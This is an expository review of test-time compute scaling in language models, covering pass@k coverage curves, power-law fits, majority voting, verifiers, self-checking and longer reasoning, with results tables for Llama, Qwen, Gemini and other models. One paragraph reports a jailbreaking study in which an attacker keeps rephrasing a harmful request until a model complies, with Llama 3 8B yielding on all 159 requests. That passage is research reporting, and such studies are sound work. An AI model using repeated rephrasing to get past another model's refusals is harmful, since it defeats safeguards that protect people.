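Two later analyses of the data, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, supply enough figures to follow two of the models across budgets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct come from the same family and differ mainly in size. Their coverage on MATH was:

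| Attempts per problem | 8B model | 70B model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 21 |
| 16 | 67% | 81% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 97% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The weaker model gained more at every step, and its overall gain was 71 points, compared with 50 for the stronger model. Strength and repeated sampling were therefore substitutes for these two models on this benchmark. But a much weaker model, Pythia-160M, gained less than the 8B model. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M's coverage of the same problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The 8B model, the middle of the three in strength, gained the most, which is consistent with the hump in the one-problem formula.

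On CodeContests, the stronger models gained more. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problems in 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B's share of problems solved rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, or about 10 of the 140. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 16% after 16 attempts and 38% after 10,000, so its gain from the later attempts was 22 points, about three times Gemma-2B's entire gain. These models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

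Brown and colleagues describe Gemma-2B's rise as more than 300-fold and observe that smaller models had some of the sharpest increases. That is true in relative terms, which strongly favor models that start near zero, but Gemma-2B's gain in percentage points was small.

In the same paper, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. The extra attempts made up for a weaker model, but nobody gave the stronger system 250 attempts, so the result does not show which would have gained more.

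### The same curve, shifted sideways

The most direct evidence comes from the shape of the coverage curves, which are S-shaped when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For each model family, Brown and colleagues found the highest coverage that any model reached with one attempt, then shifted every model's curve left until it started at that level. The shifted curves nearly overlapped. Within a family, every model therefore needed about the same multiple of attempts to raise coverage from one fixed level to another, but stronger models started with higher coverage.

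The two Llama models fit this description. Rough interpolation between the published figures suggests that the 8B model needs about 4 attempts to match one by the 70B model, about 70 to match 16, and about 3,300 to match 1,000. Across this range, the 8B model needs between 3 and 5 times as many attempts.

If the stronger model's curve is the weaker model's shifted sideways, both models need the same multiple of attempts to move between two levels, as in the one-problem formula. In percentage points, the stronger model gains more while the curve is getting steeper and less once it is flattening. The Llama models were mostly on the flattening part of the curve on MATH, whereas the weaker models had barely left the bottom on CodeContests.

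The overlay is less informative for the weakest models. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to match the strongest model's first, the shapes of their curves can be compared only over a tenfold range, from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so they have no curve to shift. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models saw too little code in training. The models might solve some problems with a million attempts, or none with any number, and we can't tell which from 10,000 failures per problem.

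### How much of the gain is luck?

The MATH results for small models may overstate their ability, because the grading checks only the final answer, which is often a short number or expression. Suppose a model understood none of the problems but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the right answer on each attempt. It would score 0.01% with one attempt and 63% with 10,000, more than Pythia-160M's 57%.

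Brown and colleagues did check for sound reasoning, but under much easier conditions. They read 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. Of the 15 they read on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of attempts, 11 were valid, one was not, and the other three were for a problem with a wrong answer key. This shows that when an 8B model occasionally solves a hard grade-school problem, its reasoning is usually valid. It is little evidence about a model fifty times smaller on competition problems, which may reach a correct answer once in thousands of attempts.

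Programs are harder to guess, since they must give the right output on many hidden tests. Lucky guessing would explain why Pythia has high coverage on MATH but zero on CodeContests, though so would a lack of code in its training data. The CodeContests tests also reject some correct programs, which probably lowers coverage for every model. Of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests.

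Lucky guesses add most to a model's score when it solves few problems by reasoning. At large sampling budgets, they can therefore make weak models appear to catch up, and make repeated sampling look like a better substitute for model strength than it is. But the gap between the two Llama models had already narrowed from 21 points to 14 after 16 attempts, and guesses that succeed once in thousands of tries cannot explain that.

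### Why coverage rises slowly over many problems

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. A benchmark's failure rate is the average of this chance over all its problems. It falls much more slowly because the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, and the remaining failures come from increasingly hard ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both patterns in the Pythia results on MATH. Failure on each problem fell exponentially, while the benchmark average followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same factor. (They measured the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the failure rate when that rate is small.)

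The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how success chances vary across problems. Its density is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1),

and its average, the expected score with one attempt, is a/(a + b). The number a controls how many problems have success chances close to zero, and a smaller a means a larger share of them. For a large number of attempts, the failure rate is approximately

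C · k^(−a),

where C depends on a and b but not on k. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. In a Beta distribution the share of problems below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold raised to the power a, so the unsolved share is proportional to (1/k)^a.

Making ten times as many attempts therefore divides the failure rate by 10^a, which is 10 if a = 1 but only 2.5 if a = 0.4. Equivalently, as Bay and Yearick point out, each halving of the failure rate takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, or 5.7 times as many if a = 0.4.

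Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failure falls as k^(−a) at large k if and only if the density of success chances behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. The success chances don't have to follow a Beta distribution, because the slope at large budgets depends only on the very hard problems.

### Training can shift the curve or steepen it

In this model, training can raise the one-attempt score in two ways that lead to different results from repeated sampling. It can lower b while leaving a unchanged, which makes problems easier in general, or it can raise a, which reduces the share of very hard problems.

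For example, a weak model with a = 0.4 and b = 20 scores 2% with one attempt. Training might turn it into either of two stronger models, both of which score 16.7% with one attempt.

| Attempts | Weak model (a = 0.4, b = 20) | Shifted curve (a = 0.4, b = 2) | Steeper curve (a = 0.8, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| 100 | 51.4% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
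| 1,000 | 79.4% | 92.2% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.7% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

With any number of attempts, the model with a = 0.4 and b = 2 does about as well as the weak model does with ten times as many. Going from 1 attempt to 10, it gains 37 points and the weak model gains 13. From 10 to 100, it gains 27 points and the weak model gains 36. At large budgets, a tenfold increase in attempts divides both models' failure rates by 2.5.

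Raising a to 0.8 changes the curve's shape as well as its position. At large budgets, ten times more attempts now divide the failure rate by 6.3. The weak model also no longer needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to match it. It needs about 11 attempts to match the stronger model's first, 230 to match its first 10 and 14,000 to match its first 100. Even so, the stronger model gains fewer percentage points than the weak one from 10 attempts to 100, and far fewer from 100 to 1,000, because it has fewer unsolved problems left.

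A steeper curve therefore favours the stronger model when gains are measured by the factor by which failures fall, or by the number of attempts needed to reach a high target. When gains are measured in percentage points, the advantage still reverses as budgets grow. These two stronger models are indistinguishable with one attempt, so judging what training did requires looking at the whole curve.

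The real Llama models look more like the shifted case. Singh and Singh report that between 16 and 1,000 attempts on MATH, the 8B model's failure rate fell from 33.1% to 6.7% and the 70B model's from 19.3% to 3.1%. These figures imply slopes of about 0.39 and 0.44, so the larger model's curve was slightly steeper. From 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, though, the 8B model's failures fell by a larger factor than the 70B model's. That comparison rests on a handful of problems, and both models finished with two unsolved. The data do not establish that the larger model has a higher a.

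Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a separate slope to each Pythia model. They also studied *jailbreaking*, in which an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until a model complies. For most of the commercial models they examined, the attacker's failure rate followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law, because repeated attempts succeeded on all 159 requests and left no group of very resistant ones. Models facing the same tasks can therefore have differently shaped curves.

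The slope also depends partly on the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. Almost any competent model would show a steep curve on a benchmark without very hard problems. Slopes measured on different benchmarks therefore can't be compared as if they depended only on the models.

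### Correlated attempts and unreachable problems

The calculations so far treat attempts at one problem as independent. Bay and Yearick tested this assumption with results from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions, and these changes produced a correlation between attempts of only about 0.0007. Independence is therefore a good assumption for repeated attempts with fixed settings.

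Across a whole benchmark, attempts are still strongly correlated, because two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. If one succeeds, the problem is probably easy, so the other will probably succeed too. Bay and Yearick estimate this correlation, ρ, at 0.48 for the 8B Llama model on MATH and 0.61 for the 70B model. The larger model has more problems that it solves either almost always or almost never.

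This has a direct effect on the gain. If a model's average score with one attempt is s, a second attempt adds

s · (1 − s) · (1 − ρ).

If both models' attempts were equally correlated, the 70B model would gain more from a second attempt, because its score of 48% is closer to 50%, where s(1 − s) peaks. But its attempts are more correlated, which cancels the advantage, and both models gain about 10 points. On GSM8K, the 70B model had a slightly lower correlation than the other model (0.41 against 0.47), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These results don't show that stronger models' attempts are generally more correlated.

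The correlation also limits how much repeated attempts improve an estimate of a benchmark average. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 attempts at one problem provide about as much information about the average one-attempt score as one attempt at each of two problems. Measuring coverage at large k still requires many attempts, but a benchmark with only a few very hard problems gives a poor estimate of the slope no matter how often a model tries them.

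A model may have exactly zero chance of solving some problems. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage then levels off at one minus the share of such problems. Training can help in a third way here, by making some of these problems solvable. Suppose a weak model can solve 40% of problems and a strong one 80%, and that both have the same spread of success chances on the problems they can solve. The strong model then has twice the weak model's coverage at every budget, and it gains twice as many percentage points from any increase in attempts. Strength and repeated sampling are therefore complements even at large budgets.

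This pattern is more likely to appear on CodeContests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems there, compared with only 2 of 128 on MATH. But 10,000 failures do not prove that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would still fail every time more than a third of the time. Coverage was also still rising, from 29% after 1,000 attempts to 38% after 10,000. So 10,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a true ceiling on coverage from a long tail of problems that the model solves very rarely, and coverage would keep rising toward a million attempts only in the second case.

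### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Most researchers can't run 10,000 attempts per problem, so many compare models by extrapolating from fewer attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works with three to six models on each of several benchmarks. They gave each forecasting method a small sample and checked its predictions against results from the full 10,000 attempts.

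Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes gave poor forecasts, sometimes predicting coverage above 100%. The earlier method of Schaeffer and colleagues did better, but its forecasts were too low at large k. Kazdan and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and used more of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as the alternatives for every model and budget they tried.

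They also explain why an early slope can mislead. Suppose a model has mastered most problems but finds a few extremely hard, so that its failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. Between 1 and 10 attempts, failure drops from 100% to 17%. Between 100 and 1,000, it drops only from 7.2% to 5.1%. An experimenter who stopped at 10 attempts would greatly overestimate the gain from the next thousand, and could wrongly rank this model above one that improves more slowly at first but does better with many attempts.

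Using the Beta distribution means making an assumption about problems for which the sample contains little information. When Singh and Singh fitted it to the Llama results as they would look with 64 attempts per problem, it overstated the failure rate on MATH after 1,000 attempts by 33% for the 8B model and 43% for the 70B model. On GSM8K, it predicted that the 70B model would fail on 0.001% of problems, but the estimate from the full data was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one problem, which the model had solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts.

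Their main objection applies to every forecasting method. If each problem gets n attempts, the results generally do not determine coverage at any k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of two problems, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt and the other with a 1 in 100,000 chance, it will almost certainly solve neither. With 1,000 attempts at each, it has a 63% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second. Adding more problems gives a more precise count of those with no successes, but does not show how many are of each kind.

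Singh and Singh calculated the uncertainty for the two Llama models on MATH. Results from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with a failure rate after 1,000 attempts of 0.09% to 16.8% for the 8B model and 0.003% to 7.6% for the 70B model. Going from 16 attempts to 1,000 could therefore add between 16 and 33 points for the 8B model and between 12 and 19 for the 70B model. Because these ranges overlap, 16 attempts per problem are too few to show which model gains more. With 64 attempts, the estimated gains narrow to about 26 points for the 8B model and 16 for the 70B model, so the weaker model clearly gains more, although this calculation assumes far more problems than the 128 in the actual test.

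## Does selecting or searching with a checker favour weak or strong models?

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user usually needs a single answer, and something has to choose it. The overall success rate is therefore

success = coverage × conversion,

where *conversion* is the chance of choosing a correct answer when at least one candidate is correct. Yang and colleagues, whose programming tests appeared earlier, also had models write three answers to each of 60 mathematics problems and then judge which one to submit. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote at least one correct answer on 38 problems but submitted a correct one on only 30. Its coverage was 63% and its conversion 79%, for a success rate of 50%, slightly below the 52% it scored with a single answer.

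A stronger base model has higher coverage at a given number of attempts, but its effect on conversion is less obvious. More of its candidates are correct, so even a random choice succeeds more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. The effect also depends on the checker, because a test suite stays the same for every model, while a model that judges its own answers may judge better as it gets stronger.

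### Voting needs the right answer to be the most common one

Majority voting is the simplest way to choose, since it needs no verifier. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. With eleven attempts, the vote is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

Σ C(11, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(11−j), summed from j = 6 to 11.

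| Right on one attempt | Right after a vote of eleven | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | −15 |
| 60% | 75% | +15 |
| 75% | 97% | +22 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | +10 |

More votes widen the gap between the two models. With 101 attempts per question, the majority answer is correct on 98% of such questions for the model that is right 60% of the time, and on 2% for the model that is right 40% of the time. Voting makes a model's answers more consistent, which helps only if the right answer is already its most common one. Around the 50% threshold, stronger models therefore gain more from voting, although the gain shrinks again as accuracy approaches 100%.

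When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win a vote. If a model is right 30% of the time, a large enough vote will pick the correct answer when the errors are spread over seven other answers at 10% each, but a wrong one when 40% of the attempts make the same mistake.

Bay and Yearick measured the effect of scattered errors using the same Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct results on MATH that they used to test independence. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting got 45% of them right, compared with about 27% for a single attempt. Coverage was 88%, so on 43% of the problems the model produced the right answer at least once but voting did not select it. Voting accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts.

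Even weak models can therefore gain from voting. Bay and Yearick calculate that voting raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 77% to 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 93% to 97% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The smaller model gained more percentage points, but the larger one cut its error rate by a larger factor (2.3 versus 1.8).

### What a fixed verifier adds

A verifier can pick out a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. Suppose it accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. By Bayes' rule, the accepted answer is correct with probability

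p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The verifier multiplies the model's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), by t/f. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers (t) and 10% of wrong ones (f) raises the odds ninefold. This lifts a model from 5% to 32%, from 25% to 75%, or from 90% to 99%, so the middle model again gains the most percentage points. The weakest model also needs the most compute, because it makes about seven attempts for each accepted answer, while the strongest makes about 1.2.

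A perfect verifier has f = 0, so only coverage limits the system. If f is above 0, this procedure's accuracy can't exceed the value given by the formula, however many attempts the model makes.

The formula treats t and f as the same for every model, which may be wrong if stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing models of different sizes as solvers and verifiers. The solver wrote 128 answers to each problem, the verifier filtered them, and the gain was the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. With the other model held fixed, the gain rose with the size of the verifier and fell with the size of the solver. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to larger solvers making errors that are harder to detect, but the formula predicts a similar decline for any solver already past the peak, even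 if its errors are as easy to detect as before.

### Search guided by a scoring model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared ten models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their verifiers were *process reward models*, which are language models trained to score each step of a solution. In *best-of-N*, the solver writes N complete answers and the scoring model helps pick one. Beam search is guided search in which the scoring model selects the best few versions of each step. Liu and colleagues matched the method to each solver and report these scores, in percent:

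| Solver | One attempt | Majority vote | With scoring model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 14.2 |
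| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 8.0 |

Within each family, the gain from the scoring model falls steadily as the solver gets stronger, so strength and test-time compute are substitutes in these tests. The scoring model cut the failures of the 0.5B Qwen model by a factor of 2.9 and those of the 72B model by 2.0, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on measuring gains in percentage points. The larger models also still had solvable problems left, since the four largest Qwen models all finished at about 91%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 97% with one attempt.

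In the Llama family, by contrast, voting alone helped the stronger model more. The 3B model gained 17 points and the 1B model gained 13, as one would expect if the 1B model's most common answer was more often wrong.

These results depend heavily on the scoring model. When Liu and colleagues guided Llama-3.1-8B with some weaker scoring models, search did worse than majority voting. In one example, the scoring model rated short solutions highly, which led the search to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that scoring models generalize poorly to solvers whose solutions differ from those in their training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing a 7B scoring model with a 72B one raised its score from 88% to 91%.

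Small models did better when the scoring model selected each step, while large models did better with best-of-N. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model usually gets the intermediate steps right without help, so step-by-step selection adds little.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tried the opposite pairing, a small verifier with mostly larger solvers. They trained a 1.5B model to score answers, then used it with reasoning models of 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Choosing the answer with the highest total score across all the responses that gave it beat plain voting at every solver size. Choosing the single response with the highest score did much worse than voting when there were many candidates.

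On the 2025 AIME, the 32B solver scored 52% with one attempt and 67% with a vote over 32 attempts. Picking the answer that the small verifier scored highest gave 61%, and weighting the votes by the verifier's scores gave 69%. Weighting added about 2 points to the 15 gained from voting, for about 2% more computation.

In a large pool, a flawed verifier is more likely to overrate at least one wrong answer, and one is enough to make it choose wrongly. If it gives the top score to 1% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one gets the top score is 4% among four wrong candidates and 72% among 128. A weak solver produces more wrong candidates for every correct one, so it needs a more reliable verifier than a strong solver does.

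### Does a strong verifier hide a weak solver?

To judge whether weak models make better use of test-time compute, we need to know how much of the gain comes from the verifier's own training. The source of the gain may not matter to a user who has a good verifier.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, much of the small models' gain may come from the scoring model's own ability. One of their 7B scoring models started out as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which solves 79.8% of the same problems in one attempt. The 0.5B Qwen model and the 1B and 3B Llama models solved fewer, even with a scoring model's help. Anyone able to run the 7B scoring model could therefore have got better results by asking the model it was made from.

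The compute totals also leave out the scoring model's training. Liu and colleagues compare Llama-3.2-3B plus search with the 405B Llama model and count 1.62 × 10²³ training operations for the 3B system, which matches the solver alone. They also report that pretraining a 7B Qwen model takes 7.56 × 10²³ operations, almost five times as many. The whole system still took far less training than the 405B model, but most of that training may have gone into the scoring model.

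The gap between weak and strong solvers is wider on harder problems. With search, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 76% on MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 91%, a gap of 15 points. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 10% and 37%, a gap of 27 points. A scoring model can only choose from what the solver writes, so it can't help a solver that never produces a workable approach.

A verifier such as a test suite is less of a problem because it has no general skill at solving the task, but it still provides information that a user may not have for other tasks. To find out what the solver contributes, researchers can test several solvers with the same verifier, as Song and colleagues did, or remove the outside verifier and have each model judge its own answers.

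### Models that judge their own answers

When a model judges its own answers, a stronger model should be better at both solving and checking. Song and colleagues tested this on several families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, before the training that turns them into assistants. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, gained nothing from most ways of checking, even though they solved some problems. With the more reliable checking methods, the *relative* gain (the average share of the possible improvement that filtering achieved) rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The gain in percentage points showed no such trend.

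In one comparison of four Qwen-2 models, the gain rose and then fell with model size. When an answer had to pass three kinds of self-check, the gain was 3.1 points for the 0.5B model, 7.6 for the 1.5B, 5.5 for the 7B and 3.7 for the 72B. Stronger models' better judgment seems to increase the gain, while their smaller room for improvement seems to reduce it, so which model appears to gain more again depends on the measure.

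On some tasks, only strong models could check their own answers. Song and colleagues gave the Qwen-2 models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models solved about 1% to 2% of them and gained almost nothing from self-checking, while the 72B model rose from 9% to 26%. Checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in, but it still takes careful reasoning, which the smaller models may have lacked. On trivia questions, no model gained as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds little information.

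*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used a much larger budget to compare two versions of Gemini 1.5, the stronger Pro and the cheaper Flash. Each model wrote 200 answers to a question, then checked the promising ones up to 50 times each. On 140 logic puzzles, Pro solved 63 in one attempt and Flash solved 65. Self-checking raised Pro to 97 and Flash to 84. When Flash checked Pro's answers, the result was also 84, so Pro's whole advantage on these puzzles came from better checking.

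When each model checked its own answers to 200 mathematics questions, Pro's score rose from 104 to 135 and Flash's from 96 to 104. When Flash checked Pro's answers, the score was 119, so Pro was better here at both writing answers and choosing among them. On 500 easier mathematics problems, the gains were almost equal, at 41 problems for Pro and 38 for Flash. Zhao and colleagues ran each test only once because of the cost, which they estimated at up to $650 per question.

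They also found that Pro's conversion improved as it wrote more answers, even though it had more wrong ones to reject. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to include a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify, and they expect stronger models to benefit for the same reason. This is compatible with the view of Song and colleagues that a stronger solver's errors are harder to detect, since such a solver may write correct answers that are easier to accept and wrong answers that are harder to reject, raising both t and f.

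Self-checking can also help models that solve few problems, if checking takes much less work than solving. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 questions that require long web searches. GLM-4.5 used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. With eight attempts, replacing plain voting with self-checking raised GLM-4.5's score from 36% to 45% and the weaker Kimi K2's from about 10% to 18%. The two gains are too close to show which model benefited more.

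### When the model guides its own search

A model can also judge partial solutions and use its judgments to direct a search. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) tested this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. At each of three steps, the model proposed operations and rated whether each result could still lead to 24, and the program kept the five highest-rated results.

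With a single written chain of reasoning, GPT-4 solved 4% of the games and GPT-3.5 solved 3%. With search, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 games and GPT-3.5 solved 19%. The stronger model gained 70 percentage points and the weaker one 16, although they had scored within one point of each other without search.

Part of the explanation is that the search has to keep a correct partial solution at every step. If the three steps were equally hard, a 74% success rate would correspond to 90% per step, and 19% to about 57%. A moderate difference at each step therefore becomes a large difference at the end. The difference did not show up in single attempts because both models' success rates were close to zero.

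When GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 judged, they solved 64% of the games. With the roles swapped, they solved 31%. Compared with using GPT-3.5 for both jobs, using GPT-4 as the proposer added 45 percentage points, and using it as the judge added 12. In the Gemini logic puzzles, the judge made the difference, so which job benefits more from a stronger model depends on the task.

Creative writing gave the opposite result. GPT-4 rated short passages for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10. Compared with planning and writing once, search with voting raised GPT-3.5's average by about 1.5 points and GPT-4's by 0.6. GPT-4 had less to gain because its passages were already fairly coherent, at least according to its own ratings.

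### Five cheaper models on four kinds of task

The programming and mathematics tests of Yang and colleagues are part of a larger benchmark, SELF-POT, published in October 2026. It contains 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and the 30 command-line tasks described earlier. Five cheaper models attempted all 350 tasks with and without extra compute, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once as a reference.

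The table gives each model's score with an ordinary attempt and with extra compute. The programming scores come from the two-program test described earlier, in which public example tests determined which program was submitted. In mathematics, each model judged three of its own answers. In the workflows, each model drafted several plans, chose one and carried it out.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Workflows |
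|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 66% → 81% | 65% → 68% | 14% → 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76% → 82% | 52% → 50% | 0% → 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87% → 91% | 42% → 45% | 12% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% → 97% | 53% → 58% | 9% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% → 99% | 77% → 87% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 93% | 95% | 92.5% |

In programming, the weakest model gained the most, and the strongest had almost no room to gain. Yang and colleagues used example tests to choose from sets of three programs, and picked a correct one in 453 of the 457 sets that contained one, a conversion rate of 99%. The gain therefore depended almost entirely on coverage, which is how often a set contained a correct program.

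GLM-5's score depended heavily on how its submissions were chosen. It wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems, but submitted a correct one for 55 when it chose by its own judging. Keeping the first available program whenever judging failed raised this to 78, and choosing with the example tests raised it to 87. GLM-5 wrote reasonably good programs but needed a better way to choose among them, which is easy to miss from its score alone.

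In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, the strongest of the five models gained most. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 problems solved to 52, while the other models changed by between −1 and +3. This is weak evidence that stronger models are better at judging their own answers, because Flash's gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and each model tried each problem only once. Voting among the same three answers would have given Flash 50 correct, only two fewer than its own judgment did.

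Yang and colleagues also tested revision, in which a model criticizes its answer and may rewrite it. If a model starts with accuracy p, fixes a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)·r − p·d.

If revision repairs 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its correct ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. At the same repair rate, a stronger model must therefore spoil a smaller share of its correct answers to benefit from revision. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had enough context to be included, and neither model's score changed by more than two problems in mathematics or programming.

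In the workflow results, planning seemed to help strong models and harm weak ones, with most of the harm coming from failures to follow the procedure. GPT-OSS failed at some stage in as many as 117 of the 160 workflows and MiniMax in as many as 159, often before carrying out any plan. MiniMax's average cost fell from 9 cents per workflow to less than 1 cent, so the version meant to use extra compute used much less. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether weak models can benefit from comparing plans, but they do show that using extra compute can require skills beyond those needed to solve the task.

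Flash completed the procedure reliably enough to gain a few workflows from planning, but when it used extra compute to review its own progress after every two turns, it completed only 55 workflows instead of 78. Unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which can be discarded, an action in an app may change data that later steps depend on.

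## Do stronger models gain more from longer reasoning?

Serial scaling puts the extra tokens into one longer answer instead of several separate attempts. A fourth independent attempt at a geometry problem starts from nothing, even if the third found two of the three angles. A longer answer keeps those two angles, but if one of them is wrong, the steps that depend on it can also be wrong unless the model corrects the mistake.

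### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is r^n. The longest task that the model completes with probability s is therefore

n = ln s / ln r.

With s = 50%, a model that gets 98% of steps right can manage about 34 steps, and one that gets 99% right can manage 69. The extra percentage point doubles the length because it halves the error rate. A model that gets 99.9% right can manage 693.

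| Steps in the task | r = 98% | r = 99% | r = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 61% |

If a token budget allows only 50 steps, all three models fail a 100-step task. Doubling the budget raises the success rate by 13 percentage points for the least reliable model and 90 for the most reliable, so stronger models gain more from longer reasoning here. Repeated sampling is a poor replacement on long tasks, since the 98% model would need about 24,000 attempts, on average, for each correct run of 500 steps.

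This result depends on every model needing the same number of steps for the task. If the stronger model can already solve the task in a short answer, a larger reasoning budget helps it little, and the weaker model gains more.

Self-correction also increases the number of steps a model can complete. If the 98% model corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.8%, and it can complete about 346 steps instead of 34.

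*Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) models a simpler kind of serial reasoning, in which a model rethinks its whole answer in rounds. Each round has the same chance p of correcting a wrong answer, and a right answer stays right. The probability of a right answer after N rounds is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for pass@k.

Models can also change right answers to wrong ones, as in the earlier revision example. If each round corrects a fraction u of wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of right ones, accuracy moves towards u/(u + d), regardless of where it started. With that example's rates of 20% and 5%, the limit is 80%.

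### Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022

The first prominent evidence suggested that large models gain more. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested five families of models, including GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. Their prompts included a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out, so that the model would write out its own steps.

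Writing out reasoning steps helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On the GSM8K word problems, writing out steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that took a single step, the gain was very small or negative.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. The model did hardly any better when it wrote a row of dots before its answer or when it wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the benefit came from using the steps to reach the answer.

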